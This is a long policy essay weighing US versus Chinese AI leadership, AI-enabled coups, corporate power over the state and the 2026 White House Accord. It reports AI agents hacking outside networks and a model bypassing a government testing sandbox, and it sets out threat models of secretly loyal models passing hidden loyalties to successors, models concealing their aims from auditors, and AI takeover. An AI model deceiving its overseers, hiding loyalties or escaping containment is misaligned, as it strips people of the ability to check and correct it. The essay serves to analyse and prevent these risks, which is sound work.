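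How much this matters depends on how bad Party rule would be. With the earlier invented values of 0.8 for a US-led outcome and 0.3 for a China-led one, a China that never lost control would be preferable only if the chance of an American lead ending in catastrophe were above 62.5%. With Abdullah's much closer values of 0.95 and 0.8, the threshold falls to about 16%. If his catastrophe risks of 10% for an American win and 20% for a Chinese one were swapped, an American win would still have the higher expected value, but only by 0.76 to 0.72.

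### Who is in office at the decisive moment

The regime argument begins with a doubt about what it means for "America" to control AI. If AI lets its holder crush any opposition, the question is which person holds it. A president and a Party leader have both spent their careers seeking power, and they might both refuse to give it up.

One forum writer imagined how AI might affect political power if it reliably obeyed at least one person. In his first scenario, one person gains enough power to conquer the world. He doubted that many of the likely candidates, including Trump, Xi and several heads of AI companies, would submit to voters if they could suppress any rebellion. He thought the choice of country mattered less than the choice of person, because leaders within each country differ so much in character. His preference for an American lead was clear mainly in the scenario where AI left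 existing governments much as they are, which he considered the least likely. Overall, he still slightly preferred America.

He also hoped that an unchallengeable ruler would have little reason to hurt people and would need only a little altruism to make things go well. History gives limited support for this. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched.

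Others reply that the people who govern America change often, while the state's constitution, courts and elections remain. Wagner argued that America would have several chances to change direction before AI locked anything in, while China might have none. Another participant in Tomás B.'s discussion noted that Trump has no equivalent in American companies of the Communist Party's officers in Chinese companies, so researchers and managers would decide much of what happened. The person arguing with her expected the government to take over once AI became powerful enough, just as it would never have left the first atomic bomb to a private company.

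The constitution matters more in a slow transition than in a fast one. Over a decade of gradual progress, the United States would hold at least two presidential elections. A six-month intelligence explosion in the middle of a president's term might be over before anyone voted, and whoever came out ahead might then control whether the next election took place.

In this conditional form, the regime argument is still a reason to expect a high k, the chance that a small group captures an American lead. A high k narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it unless a captured America would be worse than China.

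### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the premise that either country would control what it built. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and use the resulting superiority to draw in other countries. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) calls this a delusion. He argues that the countries are in a "suicide race", which both lose if either finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

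His main reason is that developers are closer to building AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task than to knowing how to control it. Most safety training, he wrote, teaches models not to say bad things but doesn't stop them from wanting bad things. He compared it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Later events show that containment can fail in both countries. A month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a British government testing sandbox, The Straits Times reported.

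If Tegmark is right that the chance of ruin is 90% under either country's lead, the invented values of 0.8 and 0.3 would fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap would almost disappear. But his argument against racing doesn't depend on that estimate. He thinks an American sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. The added risk from racing would therefore be far above the earlier example's 13% limit, even for someone who thought Party rule would be terrible.

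Tegmark would let companies build "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs, under national safety standards like those for medicines. More general systems would have to wait until their makers could quantify the risk, as regulators require for nuclear reactors. He expects each government to adopt such rules out of self-interest, since uncontrollable AI would remove it from power. This extends Shih's reasoning about the Party to Washington. A commenter objected that the two countries would need an agreement, because if one stopped alone, its rival could continue unopposed.

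Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. He suspected that Amodei, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–25%, would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Who leads matters a great deal under those estimates, but someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than dictatorship has more reason to stop the race than to care who wins it.

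## The view that the danger is capture by a small group in either country

Tegmark thinks it matters little which country leads because neither would control what it built. People who hold a third view assume instead that AI will do what its operators want, but they worry that a small group could use it to seize the leading country. If that happened, it would matter much less whether that country was the United States or China.

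*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes in detail how such a capture could happen. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, few people work on the subject and Forethought does much of the work. Agreement between the main texts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

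### Why rulers need other people

Anthropic describes how autocracies depend on human enforcers. This dependence also limits elected leaders, who need officials and workers as well as soldiers. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn Congress and the public against Nixon. An AI system built to obey would carry out such an order instead of resigning.

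Dictators have to fear their own supporters. Armitage (2026) reports in *Regime Fragility in the United States* that insiders brought down two thirds of the dictators in a dataset compiled by the political scientist Milan Svolik. People plotting a coup can't count on support either, because soldiers often refuse to join.

AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would end this dependence. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Even people who had helped the new ruler into office could lose their influence, because he could replace them too. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies the point to American presidents, whose power has grown before but always within human limits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions that no longer need people could stop serving them, even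 if nobody plans it.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, gives a broader account in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar begins with how unequal power already is. The three richest men are worth about $1 trillion between them, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. Advanced AI could concentrate power much further by making human labour less valuable and giving small groups huge AI workforces. An intelligence explosion could also put one developer far ahead of everyone else.

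Hadshar doesn't think a small group would need a coup to take power. In an interview with Qureshi, she doubted that checks and balances which developed over centuries, at human speed, would still work against people with vast and very fast AI workforces. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours published with the interview, Americans keep voting for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they are content because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Unlike a coup, this shift would have no clear date, and people might disagree for years about whether anyone had taken power, since rich people already influence policy.

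### Three ways to do without supporters

An AI system with singular loyalty openly obeys one person or a small group above the law. Davidson and colleagues don't expect governments or armies to adopt such systems by default, because many people will be watching what they deploy, but they worry that it could happen through decisions that each look defensible. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

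Even people acting in good faith would find it hard to write the right rule for when an AI system should refuse orders. A president has legitimate authority, and a system that refused too many orders would be useless. The system might also have to decide whom to obey in a constitutional crisis, when courts and officials disagreed about the law. A leader could mislead it more easily than he could mislead a human officer, by giving it false information about recent events.

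A secretly loyal system would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. It would adapt to each situation to pursue that party's interests, whereas a simple backdoor triggers one fixed behaviour. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and hiding it in a major company's model would have taken so much technical work that other employees would probably have noticed.

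Automated AI research would remove those employees. A chief executive could order the AI systems that replaced them to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass it to its successors, until copies reached the government and the army. Detection methods will improve too, and inserting a loyalty may leave traces in the training data. But outside auditors may not see that data, and their own AI may be too weak to find what the company's AI has hidden.

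Exclusive access to the most capable AI could help a few people seize power even if no government or army had deployed AI widely. They could use it to plan strategy, write propaganda, find loopholes in a constitution or design weapons. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Executives could demand unrestricted versions for themselves, and officials could demand them on national security grounds. Once AI did the research, few other employees would need access.

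The supply of computing power is already concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies also rent their computers to others, but concentrated ownership means that a few decisions could restrict access for almost everyone.

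The three risk factors reinforce one another, as Davidson and colleagues illustrate with an invented story. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce does so. No outside body can detect this, because the project is so far ahead of everyone who might inspect it. The army buys the systems, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

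Reeves didn't plan a coup from the start, but wanted a moderate amount of power and took more when the chance came. Davidson and colleagues think this is the most plausible pattern. His chance came when the government put all frontier development in one place for national security, which a country might also do to beat China. But every safeguard in the story fails, so it shows how each step could lead to the next, not how likely the whole sequence is.

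### How large an AI workforce could be

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as top human experts. They start from Epoch AI's projection that such a company would have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they assume 40% utilisation:

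10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, dividing by these figures would give between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so the copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

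About 20 million full-time equivalents work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high one is 2,500 times as large. Davidson and colleagues favour the high end because they think recent progress fits the lower estimates of how much computation the brain does, and they expect further gains in efficiency. The calculation assumes that the company gives all of its chips to these copies, leaving none for training new models or serving customers. It also assumes that expert-level AI exists by 2030, which can't be inferred from the number of chips.

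The argument about coups holds even without billions of AI copies. One person with 5 million tireless AI experts would have more help than any plotter in history, provided that the experts could also act in the world. A faction whose experts had designed a drone would still have to build it, and if that meant ordering parts or building factories, other people would have time to notice.

### From one country to the rest of the world

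A coup in the country that leads in AI, unlike one in most countries, might leave the rest of the world unable to respond. The new rulers could stop other countries from developing powerful AI, or develop weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. They could also sustain faster economic growth until their economy was so much larger that the rest of the world could not resist. Davidson and colleagues identify the United States as the country where this could currently happen, and China as a possibility later.

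Whether the new rulers could also achieve lock-in depends partly on whether they controlled the whole world, which would leave no outside country to force them to change. If they controlled only one state, other countries might eventually do so, unless treaties against interference protected the rulers permanently.

This complicates Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A long lead would give a responsible American government time to be careful, but a faction that captured that government would have the same time and no serious foreign rival. A narrow lead is also dangerous, because fear of falling behind might push an army to deploy obedient robots before testing them properly. Someone who worries mainly about capture should therefore want to know who would control a long lead before deciding whether to support it.

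### What one set of probabilities implies

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter, tries to estimate how likely these routes are. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that people solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

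Heads of government are involved in more than half of the risk. nonplus thinks the two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These figures are largely personal judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because nonplus gives reasons for it that others can check.

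The 23% includes the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies, so it is not the same as k, the chance that a small group captures an American lead. That route is close to what supporters of an American lead want to prevent, so that part of the risk is a reason to want America ahead. If America has an 80% chance of leading, k would be 0.23 / 0.8, or about 29%, even if the whole 23% consisted of captured American leads. That is somewhat below Abdullah's 35%. With the earlier invented values of 0.8 and 0.3, the gap would fall from 0.5 to 0.36. If the autocratic route accounted for 8 of the 23 points, an illustrative guess, k would be about 19% and the gap 0.41.

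So someone could accept nonplus's estimate in full and still clearly prefer an American lead. The estimate has more effect on what that person should work on. Let P be the chance that America leads, and assume again that a captured America is as bad as a China-led outcome. The gain in expected value from a small change is then:

- P(u − c) for each unit by which the chance of capture falls
- (1 − k)(u − c) for each unit by which the chance of an American lead rises

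Cutting the chance of capture by a percentage point is worth more than raising the chance of leading by a percentage point whenever P is greater than 1 − k. At P = 80% and k = 29%, it is worth about 13% more. At the same P and k = 19%, the two are worth almost the same. If a captured America would be worse than a China-led outcome, preventing capture is worth even more relative to leading. This comparison doesn't show which chance is easier to change, but it does mean that an American who is already confident of winning has less reason to spend effort on winning.

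The comparison with China also depends on what counts as capture there. A handful of people already run the country, and they could control AI without overthrowing an elected government. AI could, however, free one leader from depending on his colleagues. If Svolik's data are a guide, those colleagues are the people most likely to remove him, so a Chinese leader with obedient AI might be much more secure than any before him.

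The loss of human cooperation would make a China-led outcome worse as well. Suppose that permanent rule by one person is worth only 0.2, whether the ruler is American or Chinese, and that China would certainly end up with it. With k at 19%, the gap would be 0.81 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.49, almost exactly what it was before accounting for capture. Losing human cooperation narrows the gap only if it lowers the value of a US-led outcome more than that of a China-led one. That seems likely if Chinese rule would have been bad anyway, and much less likely if the Party's internal checks were preventing something worse.

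### If people don't solve alignment

The 23% does not cover futures in which AI escapes control. For someone who thinks there is only an even chance that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment, the 23% becomes about 12%. Capture could still happen in the other half of cases. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might attempt a coup with AI that only appeared loyal, and might rule for a while before the AI took power. But that would ultimately be an AI takeover, which would be about as bad whichever country it started in.

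Progress on alignment doesn't automatically reduce the danger of capture, because an AI system that reliably does what its operator wants would also serve an operator who is plotting to seize power. Safety research helps against both misalignment and capture only if developers make AI refuse illegal orders from their own bosses and from heads of government. That is as much a decision about whom AI should obey as a technical problem.

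### Whether rival companies would check one another

If several companies had equally capable AI, none could easily overpower the rest. They could inspect one another's systems for secret loyalties, and the government could buy from more than one of them. Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capability.

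Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to shrink, because the cost of developing a leading model grows about 2.5-fold a year. Some of their own evidence doesn't support this. Only four groups trained models in the most expensive class between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls about threefold a year, which lets poorer developers catch up after a year or two.

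An intelligence explosion is the best reason to expect the balance to break down. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, within four months of AI fully automating AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. That is about the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. A company four months ahead at that point would no longer have close rivals. Anyone who expects slower progress has much less reason to think one company could pull away.

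Competition between companies also protects less well against a president who works with one of them. He could restrict his partner's competitors in the name of national security, or merge them into one project. Rival companies would help most if other institutions could stop him.

### Whether preventing capture requires central power

Davidson and colleagues want companies to publish rules for how their AI behaves, let outsiders audit it for secret loyalties, and share its most powerful abilities with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want governments to require the measures for companies by law, which would have to be enforced against some of the richest companies in the world.

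The executive branch is the obvious enforcer, but its head appears in most of nonplus's scenarios. On those estimates, company leaders pose a smaller risk because the government is strong enough to stop them. Giving the government more control over AI companies could reduce the 8% risk from company leaders but increase the larger risk from heads of government. Some readers of Hadshar's account preferred to ban superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. A ban would keep everyone from having the most dangerous tools for a while, but a government would have to monitor computing power to enforce it, and might exempt itself.

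Davidson and colleagues answer that oversight can be shared. A legislature can employ its own technical experts, and independent auditors can inspect government projects as well as private ones. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it was necessary to reduce some other risk. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But he couldn't remove all of them alone, and some leaders might consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared. Leaders may also accept limits on themselves to bind their successors, as George Washington did when he declined a third term.

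These proposals are mostly for democracies. Americans could adopt them through Congress, the courts, government contracts or the companies' own rules, and a president who wanted to stop them would have to defeat several institutions. Chinese officials could copy the technical parts, such as audits for secret loyalties, but the Party leadership would decide what the auditors looked for and whether anyone acted on the findings.

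## Whether a few American companies could gain power over the state

Rules that force AI companies to accept audits or share their best systems work only if the government is strong enough to enforce them. It is strong enough in most industries, but AI companies may become an exception, because a company whose systems did much of the government's policing, fighting and paperwork would be hard to overrule. No AI company could defy Washington by force today, but one could reach that position before officials noticed or decided to act.

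### How concentrated frontier AI is

Epoch AI tracked purchases of AI chips and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. (The estimate cited earlier was more concentrated, with over two thirds going to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone.) According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and roughly three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself.

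Owning chips and building the best models are partly separate businesses. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for their computing power. If either lab tried to defy the government, officials could ask its cloud providers to cut it off. They could not do that with Google, which has both a leading model and its own data centres.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds that it is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Two more years at that rate would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. That probably won't happen, since Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI by all companies is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. But Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power does not go to frontier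 AI, so a leading lab could still grow a good deal by renting chips now used for other work.

Investors expect a few companies to become enormous. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Some AI companies also reach hundreds of millions of people directly, which is one reason Amodei included them in his list of dangers.

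But their models are still close enough in capability that a customer who distrusts one company can switch to another. The most direct argument that a company could overpower a state is about whether that will last.

### Cotra's argument

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair weaknesses that AI can exploit. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for them, and police may need it to stop murders by drone. She thinks every army will eventually depend on AI to defend its country against other countries' AI.

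Close competition between companies reduces this danger, but an intelligence explosion could end that competition by making each month of lead worth more. A lead in capability is roughly the lead in time multiplied by the speed of progress. Davidson's example of three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal speed. At that speed, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to 27 months of ordinary progress. Its rivals might go through the same acceleration three months later, but by then the leader would have had three months to use its advantage.

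During that time, human institutions and other companies' AI might be unable to defend against the leading company's systems. In Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Anthropic's model, Claude, to protect them from Claude itself.

She describes two ways the company could exploit this. It could train its AI to obey the chief executive and then sell it to the police and the army, which would leave the government relying on something like foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

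An ordinary arms maker has much less power over the state than a company that supplied AI to the military would. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets, but Air Force pilots fly them. A company that sold AI to fly the jets would replace those pilots with its own product.

Selling disloyal AI to the government seems easier than building a private arsenal. Officials might notice weapons factories, whereas the army would buy the AI and install it itself. Cyberattacks are an exception, since they need no factories. Cotra says both routes depend on how suddenly progress accelerates, since a slower change would give Congress time to pass laws.

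The argument applies even if AI remains under its makers' control. Cotra also worries about AI escaping that control, and thinks misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments. That danger would make a transition led by either country worse, whereas a company capturing the state is mainly an American problem.

### Her two remedies

Cotra would require companies to offer any model they use internally for sale. No company could then keep far better AI to itself for long, and government experts could use the same tools as the people they inspect.

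But some models are dangerous to sell. Cotra's rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking tool, to everyone or to stop using it. Selling to several vetted groups, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, would avoid this dilemma, but someone would have to choose the groups. A right to buy also wouldn't make buyers as powerful as the seller, which could run millions of copies on its own or rented chips while customers waited for whatever capacity was left.

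She also proposes that companies train models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up internal controls so that no one, including the chief executive, could secretly train them to do otherwise. This addresses the danger more directly, because an executive who wanted to seize power would lose his AI workforce. It would also allow companies to keep dangerous models off the market. But a buyer can't tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whom it would obey in a crisis, so outsiders would need to examine how the company trained it.

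Both rules would therefore need a third party to verify compliance, as Cotra acknowledges. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies equally advanced, because a closer race leaves less time for safety work and nobody knows how to keep them even. One of her readers suggested preventing AI from becoming as good as people at AI research. That would avoid the problem for as long as it worked, but it would require the government to restrain every leading company, probably including China's.

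### What the government could do to a company

A government can refuse a company permission, buy from its competitors, break it up, seize its property or arrest its executives. An intelligence explosion would weaken some of these powers more than others.

No American company needs a general federal licence to train or sell a frontier model, but the government can still stop a company from doing so by other means. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes the administration's use of export controls in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a "kill switch". Officials can also apply milder pressure through procurement by demanding inspections before they buy. They have the most leverage while several companies sell similar AI, and would lose most of it if one company became the only adequate supplier.

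Antitrust law is too slow to restrain AI companies during an intelligence explosion that lasted months. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a court didn't rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024.

Seizure is faster but legally uncertain. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he lacked the authority. Congress could grant that authority in advance. Even then, officials who seized a data centre would need people who knew how to run it, or would have to trust the AI there to help them.

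Force is the government's greatest advantage over a company. Data centres are huge, can't move and need enormous amounts of electricity. Executives live in the United States, where police can arrest them. A company could escape that force only if its AI had already spread through the systems that police and soldiers use to receive orders, or if the company had its own weapons.

So the government would probably win any confrontation it began early enough, but it might not begin one, because officials may not know how far ahead a company's internal models are and may be reluctant to find out. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that investment in data centres has sped up American economic growth and raised share prices. A president who shut down a leading lab would therefore risk political damage, even if he acted long before its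 AI could resist him.

Companies can also gain influence over the state without defying it. At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives sat beside heads of government and proposed that states share some oversight responsibilities with AI companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, on condition that governments and civil society help set the standards. Companies know things about their models that officials don't, which gives them a good claim to take part but also makes it easy for them to dominate the discussion.

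One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. This fits nonplus's estimate of only about 8% for routes that involve company leaders alone. But nationalisation would create a different danger by giving the executive branch control over whom the models obey.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, did not sign.

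The accord followed a run of incidents in which AI systems hacked outside networks. Its four points include controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and to stop models from getting into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The one-page text set no dates. In December the companies agreed on some dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

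| Check | Who carries it out | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | A team inside the company | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside audit | An auditor that the company hires | Hire one by 31 December, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Technical safety controls | The company | Announce a plan by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
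| Review of compliance | An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Each company chooses its own auditor. Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose their financial auditors too, but after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s Congress created a board that inspects those auditors and can punish them. AI auditors have no such board. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord, but the companies' promises to the government remain voluntary.

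The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", but legal penalties have to come from elsewhere. California's transparency law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Lawsuits could cost more. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. But courts mostly act after harm has happened, which would be too late if a company's AI had taken over the army.

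The accord could still help with the problem Cotra describes, because it would bring outside auditors into the leading labs. How much it helps depends on what the auditors may examine. If they test only whether models break into other computers, they would learn nothing about whom the models obey. The December promises don't include a search for secret loyalties or a duty to sell the models that companies use internally.

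An executive order of 2 June set up another source of information for officials, a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI that would give the government priority access. The government had not published the framework by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to do so. A confidential review might warn the executive branch that a company was pulling ahead, but Congress and the public couldn't judge whether anyone was acting on the warning.

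### Whether boards would restrain their executives

The accord relies on boards to act on what the auditors find. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together at Google's parent company, Alphabet. They can replace directors who resist them, so a board committee at one of these companies is independent only as long as they allow it. Nvidia has no controlling shareholder. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors.

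OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI did most of the work, a threat by staff to leave would matter much less, and whoever the AI obeyed would win. That could favour a board, but only if someone had trained the AI to obey the board over the chief executive.

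Employees' warnings have not been a reliable check either. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fortune (2026) calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's written safety policies serious efforts, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose.

### Whether voluntary commitments are worth having

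Defenders of the accord can point out that the alternative, for now, is no federal rule. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, much faster than Congress usually passes a law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law.

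People who fear presidents more than companies have another reason to prefer voluntary commitments, which give a president fewer legal tools to punish his critics or favour his friends.

Critics reply that the companies are largely supervising themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that they can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had made the same complaint about an earlier White House framework, writing, "Power does not regulate itself." According to NPR, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. A critic quoted in a Common Dreams headline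 (2026) called the arrangement "As Dangerous As It Is Absurd."

The critics have the better case on the danger of a company overpowering the state. Voluntary promises are weakest when one company is far ahead, because that company has the most to gain from breaking them and the least reason to fear its customers. The accord would be useful preparation if Congress soon made outside audits compulsory, but for now it is a substitute for a law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

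Chinese companies are much less likely to gain power over their state. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The Party's control nearly removes the danger of a corporate takeover, but it also helps one leader capture the country's AI, because no independent company could refuse him. Corporate capture therefore narrows the gap between American and Chinese leadership, though probably not by much. If nonplus's 8% applied entirely to American companies and America had an 80% chance of leading, about one American lead in ten would end in corporate capture. With the earlier invented values, that would reduce the gap from 0.5 to 0.45 and the tolerable added risk from racing from 13.3% to 12.8%.

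## Whether a president could use AI to escape legal limits

If the federal government can still overrule any AI company, the president holds most of that power. nonplus thought that an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company was one of the two most likely routes to extreme power concentration. How easily a president could take this route depends on what limits presidents now.

### Why legal limits depend on officials

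Congress restrains presidents by passing statutes and controlling spending. Courts can rule that an order is unlawful, and they usually direct their rulings at the officials who would carry out the order, not at the president. When the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the losing party was his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer. So a president who wanted to defy a court would need subordinates willing to defy it too.

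Congress's control of spending also depends on who runs the payment systems. The American Constitution Society (2025) warned that if the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, took over the Treasury's systems, the president might be able to block payments that Congress had authorised.

Officials can also delay an order, interpret it narrowly, leak it or resign. *The Unitary Executive* (2024), a law-review article, describes a draft order from December 2020, after Trump lost the election, to seize voting machines. White House lawyers opposed it, and Trump never issued it. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that American government has always relied on officials' partial independence.

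The same independence also frustrates presidents who want to do lawful things. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

### How AI could give a president control

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks AI could end this frustration. His October 2025 lecture described four ways in which AI could expand what presidents can do:

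- **Emergencies:** AI-enabled attacks could give presidents a permanent reason to use emergency powers. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies, and courts usually defer to presidents during them.
- **Enforcement:** Software could detect every violation of a law. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor cases.
- **Information:** The government could send each citizen a different, persuasive message. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government itself may say.
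- **National security:** Secrecy would hide AI systems that even their operators couldn't explain, and some operations would end before Congress heard of them.

His fifth mechanism is control over the government itself. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and proposed rule in the executive branch. Presidents now have time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. The model could predict the president's opinion on smaller ones, such as wetland permits or organic food labels, and staff could check a sample of its answers with the president.

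Most of this would be legal, which worries Rozenshtein. A president who enforced every immigration law against every violator, for example, would be using powers Congress gave him. But AI that makes lawful orders easier to carry out could also be used to carry out unlawful ones.

Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for AI that replaces officials than for AI that watches them. An official who knows that software is reading her email may become more cautious, but she can still refuse an order. Predicting a president's wishes is also hard when he often changes his mind. Rozenshtein assumed only the AI of 2025 and modest improvements to it, so more capable systems would make his argument stronger.

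### The case for presidential control

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. According to the unitary executive theory, the president must therefore control everyone who exercises that power, mainly by being able to dismiss them. The Supreme Court supported a broad power of dismissal in 1926, but less than a decade later it allowed Congress to protect the heads of some independent agencies from dismissal. In recent years it has moved back towards the theory, notably in a 2020 case about a consumer protection agency.

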